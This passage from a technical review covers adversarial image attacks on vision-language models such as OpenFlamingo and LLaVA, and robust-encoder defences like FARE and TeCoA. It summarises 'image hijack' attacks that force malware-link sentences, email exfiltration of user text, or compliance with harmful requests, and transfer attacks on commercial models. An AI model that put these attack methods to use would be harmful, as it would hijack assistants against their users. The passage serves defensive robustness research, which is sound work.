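| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

Longer targets are harder to force because the model has to output every token correctly. If an attack gave each target token a probability of 90%, a model that samples its words would write a five-token target 59% of the time and a fifteen-token one 21% of the time. OpenFlamingo can also take a few captioned example pictures before the main picture. When the attacker could alter four such examples as well, success at 1/255 rose to 86.0% for the password caption and 23.2% for the vaccination one.

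Spoiling the captions was even easier. The CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a radius of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at the smaller radius. The wrong captions were often fluent. For a herd of grazing horses, the model described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a user who couldn't see the picture would have had no reason to doubt it. At 4/255, some captions were obviously broken. For a group of giraffes, the model just repeated the words "spider web".

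### One image for any prompt

These images were made for a single known prompt, whereas a stranger who posts a picture cannot know what a user will ask about it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, therefore optimised each image over a large set of prompts and tested it on prompts outside that set. Their model was a LLaVA with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat as its language model, and they tried four behaviours:

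- The model writes a fixed sentence that sends the user to a malware site.
- It copies the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker.
- It complies with harmful requests.
- It answers as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

The table gives the success rates. Its last row is for a text-only attack, which added 32 optimised tokens to every prompt.

| Limit on the change | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Harmful requests | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
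|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Text-only attack | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

With pixel changes of at most 4/255, one image could control the model's answer to almost any question. Getting the model to answer as if a false claim were true was much harder. The Eiffel Tower image needed changes that anyone would see, but it did more than make the model repeat a phrase. The model also named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

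The comparison with text supports the argument about continuous inputs, with some reservations. The text-only attack did well on harmful requests, better than the image attack at 4/255 but worse than the one at 8/255. Its 13.5% success rate on the fixed sentence slightly understates its performance, since most of its failures did contain the sentence, followed by stray tokens. It failed completely on the leaked text.

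Schlarmann and Hein forced a caption in half of their attempts at a radius of 1/255, so the zeros at 2/255 do not establish a safety margin. They used a different model, a shorter target and a stronger optimiser, and their images had to work with only one prompt.

Bailey and colleagues also tried patches, which an attacker could use when controlling only part of what an assistant sees, such as one advertisement in a screenshot. A fixed square of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the picture, made the model output the malware sentence 95% of the time. Patches, like stickers, fall outside the ℓ∞ threat model.

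### Attacks without the model's weights

All of these attackers had the weights of the model they attacked. Zhao and colleagues assumed the attacker has only the weights of a public encoder, such as CLIP, to use as a stand-in for the target model. They chose a target sentence, had an image generator draw it, and perturbed an unrelated photograph by up to 8/255 until the stand-in gave it an embedding close to that of the drawing. They then showed the perturbed photograph to other models and asked what was in it. In a second version, they also sent the target model many slightly different pictures and used its answers to improve the perturbation.

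They used CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar the answer was to the target sentence, rather than requiring an exact match. Even unrelated sentences score around 0.4 on this scale.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Stand-in only | Stand-in plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
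| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Attacks that used only a stand-in model worked against BLIP and UniDiffuser but had almost no effect on LLaVA. BLIP also served as a stand-in in these experiments, which may explain part of its score. When the attacks also queried the models being attacked, the answers of all six moved clearly towards the attacker's target.

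An adversarial image made on one model is more likely to work on another if the two are similar, and a shared encoder makes them very similar. Schlarmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 with OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, which use the same CLIP encoder but different language models and connecting parts. COCO images altered by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions also cut LLaVA's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 25.5. Images altered to attack LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. An attacker who knows that a private product uses a public encoder may therefore be able to attack it without access to the rest of the model.

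Exact control transferred to other models much less well. The images Bailey and colleagues had made for LLaVA never made BLIP-2 produce the fixed sentence. They then optimised one image against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It worked on those models in 99.8% and 80.6% of cases, respectively, but never on BLIP-2. They explain this by saying that the transferable attacks change what a picture seems to show, while theirs hides an instruction in it.

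Transferable attacks still work on commercial models in 2026. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7%, by its own measure, on GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. Newer versions are not necessarily safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces with an altered photograph of a dog, and all three described a set of tools. Success here means that the model describes the wrong picture, which is less control than the 2023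 attacks achieved when they dictated the output word for word. The companies do not disclose how these models are built, so the results can't show how much of the weakness lies in the image encoder.

### How researchers measure robustness

Most later work on robust encoders uses the test that Schlarmann and colleagues set up in 2024. It covers two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The attacks are run on 500 random images from each dataset.

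CIDEr scores captions by counting the word sequences they share with human captions of the same picture, giving more weight to rarer sequences. The lowest possible score is zero. To find out what a useless caption scores, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions among their pictures and got an average of 3.0. LLaVA's score of 4.0 under attack at 2/255 is therefore close to the score of captions for the wrong pictures. For questions, the measure is accuracy against the answers people gave. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about two points, so a gap of one or two points between defences may be due to chance.

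A single untargeted attack can miss weaknesses. If the reference caption is "a cat sleeps on a sofa", the attack can raise the loss by steering the model to "a kitten naps on a couch", which is still correct. APGD-Ensemble, the attack used in the 2024 test, deals with this by trying several references and dropping each picture once the attack has succeeded on it. On captions it works in three stages:

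1. It runs 100 steps of APGD against each of the five human captions, using 16-bit numbers to save time.
2. After each run it sets aside the pictures whose score has fallen far enough, below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k.
3. It attacks the surviving pictures again with more exact 32-bit numbers, starting from the caption and perturbation that had done the most damage.

For questions, it uses the five most common human answers and sets aside only pictures that score zero. It then adds targeted attacks that push the model towards an answer such as "Maybe", which is nearly always wrong.

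Schlarmann and colleagues compared the new attack with the 2023 one on 200 pictures per dataset. The new attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with more than five hours for the old one, and found far more failures. The difference hardly mattered for OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP, which both attacks broke. With their own robust encoder, FARE⁴, the old attack left a CIDEr score of 67.9 on COCO at 2/255, more than twice the 30.4 left by the new one, so testing with the old attack alone would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

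The number of steps matters as much, above all for targeted attacks. Schlarmann and Hein varied it on 100 COCO pictures at 1/255:

| APGD steps | CIDEr after an untargeted attack | Success of a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Ten attack steps spoil many captions but never force the model to produce a chosen one, so a short test would make the model look resistant to targeted attacks when it is not. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same with LLaVA-1.5 using ordinary CLIP. They tried to force six texts, including a false vaccine warning and a command to send an email, on 25 pictures each. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, 500 steps forced the chosen text in every case. With changes of up to 2/255, 500 steps succeeded in 59.3% of cases and 10,000 steps succeeded in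 all of them.

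## Early 2024: adversarial fine-tuning that preserves the original embeddings

LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and several other multimodal models contain the same frozen CLIP encoder, so one robust replacement could protect them all. This works only if the rest of each model can use the replacement's output without further training. TeCoA's encoders partly failed at this because their loss ties the embeddings only to ImageNet's class names and does not constrain the embeddings' length. In February 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a loss designed for such replacements, and the machine-learning conference ICML published the work that July. The team knew the attacks well, since Croce and Hein had built AutoAttack, and Schlarmann and Hein had made OpenFlamingo produce false captions the year before.

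FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, trains a copy of CLIP's image encoder to match its embedding of a perturbed image to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. A developer can then swap the trained copy into LLaVA without changing the connecting layer or the language model.

### The FARE loss

Write $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi$ for the copy in training. The loss for a picture x is the largest squared distance between the copy's embedding of a permitted version z and the original embedding of x:

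$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The formula contains no labels and no text embeddings, so any collection of pictures would do for training.

Suppose training reduces the loss for one picture to a small number L. The copy then embeds every permitted version of the picture, including the clean one, within √L of the clean picture's original embedding. A zero-shot classifier made for the original CLIP therefore receives nearly the same input as before, and an attacker can hardly change that input. At L = 0, the copy would give the clean picture its original embedding, and no permitted perturbation would change it.

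FARE's squared distance also depends on the length of the embeddings, while TeCoA's cosine similarity depends only on their direction. If the original encoder outputs (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one outputs (6, 8), the change doesn't affect TeCoA's loss, but FARE's loss is 3² + 4² = 25.

FARE takes its training target from the original CLIP, so it also copies CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP misclassifies a husky as a wolf, FARE trains the new model to do the same, whether or not the image has been attacked. TeCoA learns from labels and can correct such errors, at least for the classes in its training set.

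The loss can't be zero for every possible picture. Ordinary CLIP can embed a perturbed picture z far from the clean picture x. The loss on x is then zero only if φ(z) equals $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$. If z were also a training picture, its own loss would be zero only if φ(z) equalled $\phi_{\text{Org}}(z)$, which is far from $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$. Training sets don't contain such pictures, but the conflict suggests why robustness has a drawback here. CLIP's embeddings change sharply with tiny changes in the pixels, and a robust copy has to lose some of that sensitivity, including some that may help it tell similar things apart.

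### Training on ImageNet without labels

Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet so that they could compare FARE fairly with TeCoA, but they did not use the labels. One training step goes as follows:

1. The frozen original encoder embeds a batch of 128 clean pictures. These embeddings are the targets.
2. PGD perturbs each picture for ten rounds, in steps of 1/255, to move the copy's embedding as far as possible from its target.
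3. The trainer computes the squared distances for the perturbed pictures and updates the copy's weights to reduce them.

When fine-tuning starts, the copy and the original are identical, so the distance between their embeddings of a clean image is zero, and so is its gradient. PGD would never move if it started at the clean image, so it has to start from a random point nearby.

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so two epochs make 2.56 million image views, or 20,000 batches. Each view takes 11 forward and backward passes, for a total of about 28 million. That is 0.22% of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training, in line with the 0.2% that Schlarmann and colleagues report. This estimate leaves out the forward pass that produces the target, which adds little, and the text encoder, which FARE does not use.

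The choice of distance measure seems to matter little. In a test on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences. Average accuracy on the zero-shot datasets stayed at 48.6% on clean images and 21.9% under attack at 4/255. They kept the squared distance because it is closely related to cosine similarity and preserves the embeddings' length.

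### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

FARE never trains on texts, yet zero-shot classification depends on the cosines between pictures and texts. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosines cannot change much if the image embeddings do not. For any picture x and text t, with $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ for the fine-tuned encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

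The proof is short. Write a and b for the original and fine-tuned image embeddings. A cosine is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length one, so the difference between the two cosines is the inner product of the scaled text embedding with

$$\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}=\frac{a-b}{\|a\|}+b\left(\frac{1}{\|a\|}-\frac{1}{\|b\|}\right)$$

The scaled text embedding has length one, so the difference is at most the length of this vector. The first term on the right has length ‖a − b‖/‖a‖. The second has length |‖a‖ − ‖b‖|/‖a‖, which is also at most ‖a − b‖/‖a‖ because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. The difference is therefore at most 2‖a − b‖/‖a‖. Swapping a and b gives the same bound with ‖b‖ in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds holds.

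Suppose an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5. Each cosine can then change by at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the cat cosine fell by 0.1 and the dog cosine rose by 0.1, the cat prompt would lose 0.2 relative to the dog prompt, far more than its lead of 0.02 in the earlier example. The theorem guarantees that the cat prompt stays ahead only if the embedding moves by less than 0.05, or 0.5% of its length, so that each cosine changes by less than 0.01.

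The bound is somewhat pessimistic. A vector of length 10 that moves by 0.5 can turn by at most 2.9 degrees, which changes a cosine by at most 0.05. Cosines with similar prompts also tend to rise and fall together. But real encoders move much further than in this example. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet pictures that they had not used for training:

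| Pictures | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 236.9 | 32.7 | 292.7 | 47.6 |
| Perturbed by up to 4/255 | 903.8 | 301.9 | 103.9 | 335.0 | 81.9 |

The square root of 47.6 is 6.9, so FARE⁴ moves the embedding of a typical clean picture by about 6.9. If embeddings had length 10, the theorem would only limit the change in each cosine to 1.4, and the largest possible change is 2. For the theorem to guarantee that a lead of 0.02 is preserved, the embeddings would need a length of about 1,400. The theorem gives a reason to train for a small distance, but experiments are needed to show whether FARE classifies well.

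The measurements do show that the training worked as intended. An attack moves the original CLIP's embedding by about 30 (again taking the square root), while FARE⁴'embedding under attack is about 9 from the original clean embedding. TeCoA⁴'s embeddings are about 17 from the original even without an attack. This comparison favours FARE because FARE was trained to reduce this distance. TeCoA's robust accuracy shows that an encoder can be far from the original CLIP and still be stable around its own clean embeddings.

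Training FARE with a larger radius moves its embeddings of clean images further from the original CLIP embeddings but keeps its embeddings of perturbed images closer to them. FARE² and FARE⁴ therefore balance compatibility and robustness differently.

### How robustness reaches the patch vectors

LLaVA doesn't use the embedding that appears in FARE's loss. CLIP's image encoder processes one vector, or token, for each patch of the picture, plus a class token that gathers information about the whole picture. According to *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026), CLIP's image embedding is a linear projection of the class token, and CLIP's contrastive training doesn't use the final layer's patch vectors. FARE's loss doesn't use them either. LLaVA takes its patch vectors from the second-to-last layer, and OpenFlamingo also uses all the tokens.

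A loss of zero therefore guarantees that the copy is a perfect substitute for zero-shot classification, but not for LLaVA. In principle, training could leave the patch vectors vulnerable to attack and rely on the last layer, which LLaVA never uses, to correct the damage. The patch vectors could also change on clean pictures in ways that cancel out in the class token.

Attention makes this unlikely. In every layer, it lets each vector take in information from all the others, and *microCLIP* (2025) notes that the patch vectors contribute implicitly to CLIP's training in this way. During FARE's training, the gradient from the class token passes back through the patch vectors and changes the weights that produce them. If a perturbation heavily disturbs the patch vectors, it also disturbs the class token in layer after layer, so the simplest way to keep the class token steady is probably to keep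 the patch vectors steady too.

In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues tried a loss on all the tokens. It needed more memory and compute but brought no improvement, so they used only the class token.

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested the link between the class token and the patch vectors by perturbing pictures to change one or the other. The attacks targeted only the output of LLaVA's encoder and didn't use the language model. With ordinary CLIP and a radius of 4/255, attacking the class token cut the COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors cut it to 7.1. A disturbance of the class token therefore carries over only partly to the patch vectors.

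They also attacked the patch vectors of the robust encoders, at a radius of 8/255. LLaVA's COCO score was 3.7 with CLIP, 25.3 with TeCoA⁴ and 48.6 with FARE⁴. So FARE had made the patch vectors more robust even though its loss didn't include them. Schlarmann and colleagues lowered the FARE⁴ score to 40.9 at a radius of only 4/255 by attacking through the whole of LLaVA, so 48.6 is not a worst case.

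### Zero-shot classification: the gain is mostly in clean accuracy

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on the 13 datasets not used in training, and the accuracy on ImageNet. All the robust encoders were trained with the same recipe. The attack is the 100-step APGD test described earlier, run on 1,000 pictures from each dataset.

| Encoder | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
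|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 80.2 | 37.3 |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 16.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training radius, but its advantage under attack is much less clear. FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by 3.6 points at 2/255 but by only half a point at 4/255, and that half point comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue samples with two possible answers. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on clean PCAM pictures and 50.2% under attack, probably because it gives nearly every picture the same answer with or without an attack. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE⁴ and 30.9% for TeCoA⁴.

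FARE² is less robust than TeCoA² by 6.5 points at 4/255, twice the training radius. The pattern is the same for the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder trained at 1/255: FARE and TeCoA are nearly equal at that radius, with 38.0% and 38.2%, but at 4/255 FARE falls to 2.9% and TeCoA to 9.6%. This may be because TeCoA's loss keeps falling as the correct class pulls further ahead of the others, which leaves some spare margin against larger attacks. FARE reproduces the original CLIP's narrow margins and only limits how far an attack within the training radius can move the embedding.

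The results for single datasets suggest the same:

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA⁴, clean | FARE⁴, clean | TeCoA⁴, 4/255 | FARE⁴, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 77.9 | 37.9 | 63.8 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 38.4 | 58.1 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 11.8 | 22.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Pet breeds | 93.2 | 76.1 | 87.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 37.1 | 34.6 |
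| Satellite pictures | 62.6 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 11.1 |

FARE⁴ recovers much of the accuracy on cars and flowers that TeCoA⁴ had lost, as expected, since its loss doesn't depend on ImageNet's class names. But its lead of almost 20 points on clean flower pictures disappears under attack, because a perturbation of 4/255 is still enough to make it confuse similar species. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite pictures, FARE⁴'s clean accuracy is lower than TeCoA⁴'s. Both datasets look unlike ImageNet's photographs, and FARE's loss preserves the embeddings only for pictures like those it trains on.

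TeCoA clearly outperforms FARE on ImageNet because its training uses the ImageNet labels. Someone who needs a robust classifier for a known set of classes and has labelled pictures of them has little reason to choose FARE.

### Captions and questions with a replaced encoder

Preserving the embeddings helps more in multimodal models. Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, changed nothing else, and attacked the whole model with APGD-Ensemble. COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and the others are accuracy in per cent. Each cell gives the clean result, then the result at 4/255.

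| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 1.0 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 / 30.3 | 57.1 / 15.3 | 24.1 / 8.8 | 66.9 / 21.8 | 61.6 / 19.0 |
| FARE² | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 17.5 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 71.1 / 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 55.2 / 24.0 |
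| FARE⁴ | 102.4 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 22.8 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 65.0 / 26.3 |

The average mixes two kinds of score, so it is useful only for comparing encoders. On clean images, FARE⁴ beats TeCoA⁴ by almost ten points and also beats TeCoA², which was trained with smaller perturbations. The connecting layer was not retrained, so this is good evidence that FARE's patch vectors stay closer than TeCoA's to those LLaVA was trained on.

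Under attack at 4/255, FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA⁴ shrinks to 2.3 points, and much of that may come from FARE⁴'s higher clean scores. On COCO, both models keep 40% of their clean score, and on the other three datasets TeCoA⁴ keeps the larger share. On VQAv2, TeCoA⁴ is also about one point more accurate under attack, though with 500 questions that gap may be chance.

FARE⁴ still lowers LLaVA's performance on clean images by 11 points. The relative drop is largest on TextVQA, where accuracy falls by a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%. Reading words in an image depends on small details, and a model trained to ignore slight pixel changes may miss some of them. FARE² lowers performance on clean images by only five points on average.

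The pattern was similar in OpenFlamingo. The average clean score was 53.0 with CLIP, 47.5 with FARE⁴ and 41.9 with TeCoA⁴. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 0.4, 14.3 and 13.7, respectively. The larger LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, scored 119.1 on COCO with CLIP and 111.9 with FARE². Schlarmann and colleagues measured only clean performance for this model because the attacks would have taken too much compute.

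The score of 26.3 is far above 1.0 but also far below 65.0, and an attacker who only wants a wrong answer still succeeds on most pictures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, judge that FARE's overall robustness remains limited. In one of their examples, at 2/255, a LLaVA with FARE's encoder mistook a construction crane for a giraffe. They were presenting a rival method, but Schlarmann and colleagues' figures support their judgement. Malik and colleagues attribute the limited robustness to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings.

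### Attacks that dictate the output

FARE's best results are against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues repeated their 10,000-step test on LLaVA with each robust encoder, using the same six texts on 25 pictures each. The attack ran through the full model, including the robust encoder, and counted as successful only if LLaVA's answer contained the exact text.

| Radius | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
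|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

Each encoder was attacked 150 times, so a 2.0% success rate is three successes. Even zero successes in 150 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. Schlarmann and colleagues concluded that hidden attacks on users "are no longer possible" with their encoder, which is a stronger claim than an experiment of this size can support. Their conclusion also applies only to radii up to 4/255.

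TeCoA⁴ does as well as FARE⁴ here, so the security does not depend on preserving the embeddings. However, FARE gives better captions. In one example, LLaVA with FARE⁴ still described an attacked picture of a yellow train as a yellow train on the tracks, but with TeCoA⁴ it described a yellow bus at a petrol station.

An attack can still do harm when it fails to make the model output the target text. In one example, the image showed a skier in a red jacket and the target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". LLaVA with FARE⁴ did not output this text, but it described a man standing in front of a computer screen. The exact-match test counts this attack as a failure, although it moved the caption away from the skier and perhaps towards the subject of the target text.

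### Images made on another model

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on the 500 COCO pictures they had altered by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions. The pictures misled LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, which scored 25.5, but LLaVA scored 108.8 with FARE⁴ and 93.5 with TeCoA⁴. Perturbations made for ordinary CLIP thus had no visible effect on the robust encoders. Both robust scores are slightly above the clean ones, but the clean scores cover the whole dataset, so the difference does not mean that the attack improved the captions.

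In this test, the stand-in model had a fragile encoder. Mei and colleagues also used robust ones, at a radius of 8/255. The table's rows show the encoder they used to prepare the images, and the columns show the encoder in the LLaVA that captioned them.

| Images prepared on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | LLaVA with FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
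| FARE⁴ | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Images prepared on ordinary CLIP again did not substantially lower scores with the robust encoders, even at twice the radius. But images prepared on TeCoA⁴ cut the score with FARE⁴ to 25.1, well below the 48.6 from images prepared on FARE⁴ itself. An attacker can download the weights of both encoders, so a developer who deploys FARE should not assume the attacker will use ordinary CLIP. The result also shows that the attack on FARE⁴'s own patch vectors had failed to find much more harmful images within the same radius.

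### Clean pictures: invented objects and science questions

Multimodal models sometimes report objects that are not in a picture, an error called hallucination. In the POPE benchmark, a model is asked whether a named object appears in a COCO photograph. The absent objects include random ones, common ones, and ones that often appear with the objects in the picture, such as a knife with a plate. The F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects it finds, so it also penalises missed objects.

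| Benchmark, clean pictures | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, mean F1 | 84.5 | 75.9 | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
| Science questions, accuracy | 64.5% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 59.9% | 62.3% |

FARE⁴ loses eight points on POPE, and TeCoA⁴ loses twelve. Some of the errors involve obvious things. In one example, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answered that there were no people in a picture full of them.

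The science questions come from ScienceQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and the robust encoders lose much less accuracy on them. Schlarmann and colleagues concluded that FARE does not harm LLaVA's ability to reason. This is plausible because the language model is unchanged. But the questions also come with explanatory text, and a model that can use the text depends less on the picture.

They also found that both robust encoders gave some protection against jailbreak images. They presented FARE as suitable for practical use because most users will not give up ordinary performance for robustness. By that standard FARE² is the better choice, since it loses five points on LLaVA's captioning and question answering with clean images, but three of the 150 attempts to force a chosen text succeeded against it at 4/255. None succeeded against FARE⁴, which loses more than twice as much on clean images.

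## 2024–2026: improvements to text-guided fine-tuning

FARE doesn't use class names, but many researchers kept TeCoA's text-guided loss and tried to improve it. Some added terms that keep the encoder close to the original CLIP. Others replaced the bare class names with better texts, or ImageNet with captioned pictures from the web. Most of these methods are a few points more robust than TeCoA. The TGA-ZSR paper reported a much larger gain, 23.84 points over FARE, but the gain disappeared when another group trained both methods on ImageNet, using each method's own training recipe.

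### Matching the original model's predictions

TeCoA's loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. A prediction of 88% cat and 12% dog therefore has the same loss as one of 88% cat and 12% truck, although only the first fits what CLIP has learned about animals. PMG-AFT, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2024, adds two terms that compare whole predictions:

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}}\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

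Here $P_{\text{adv}}$ stands for the class probabilities that the fine-tuned encoder gives a perturbed picture. $P_{\text{orig}}$ stands for those that the original CLIP gives the same perturbed picture, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ for those that the fine-tuned encoder gives the clean picture. Both weights are 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

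$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The divergence is zero when the original and fine-tuned encoders give the same probabilities. Suppose the original CLIP gives a picture probabilities of 88.1% for cat, 11.9% for dog and 0.001% for truck. If the fine-tuned encoder swaps the dog and truck probabilities, TeCoA's loss stays at 0.13, but the divergence rises from zero to about 1.1.

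The term with $P_{\text{orig}}$ is limited because the original CLIP has no defence, so the perturbed picture may fool it too. When training starts, the two encoders are identical, so the attack fools both equally and this term is zero. The ablation results fit this explanation. Adding the term to TeCoA raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3%, but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Also adding the term with $P_{\text{clean}}$ raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

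Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged their results over 16 datasets. Their test attack, ten-step PGD, was too weak for the absolute figures to be reliable. Unmodified CLIP still averaged 17.4% robust accuracy under it, with 42.2% on CIFAR-10. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) measured an average of only 4.9% for the same model when they used 100 steps in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. But PMG-AFT was also more robust than TeCoA under AutoAttack, with 17.9% accuracy against 10.3%, and later groups confirmed that it is the more robust of the two.

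### Matching attention maps

Yu and colleagues noticed that an attack changes which parts of a picture match the class name. In several of their examples, the best match moved from an animal's head to the background or another object. Their method, TGA-ZSR, tries to prevent this. It multiplies the feature vector of each patch by the text embedding of the correct class, which gives a map of how well each part of the picture matches that text:

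$$A(x)=f_g(x)\cdot g(t)^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $f_g(x)$ holds the patch features and $g(t)$ is the text embedding. With $A_0$ for the original CLIP's map, $x$ for the clean picture and $z$ for the perturbed one, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\|A(z)-A_0(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A(x)-A_0(x)\|_2$$

The α term keeps the map of a perturbed picture close to the original CLIP's map of the clean picture, and the β term does the same for the map of a clean picture. Unlike PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR makes both comparisons against the original CLIP's output for the clean picture.

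After training on Tiny-ImageNet, TGA-ZSR averaged 42.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, compared with 32.5% for PMG-AFT. Under AutoAttack the two were nearly equal, at 30.9% and 30.8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the improvement against such attacks was limited.

Yu and colleagues also used different weights in the two tests, setting β to 0.05 for PGD and 0.009 for AutoAttack. In the PGD tests, lowering β to 0.03 cut the score from 42.0% to 31.6%, and raising α from 0.08 to 0.09 cut it to 32.3%. Almost all of the lead over PMG-AFT therefore depends on a narrow choice of weights that was not used for AutoAttack. A plausible explanation is that these weights make the gradients less useful to PGD without making the encoder much more robust.

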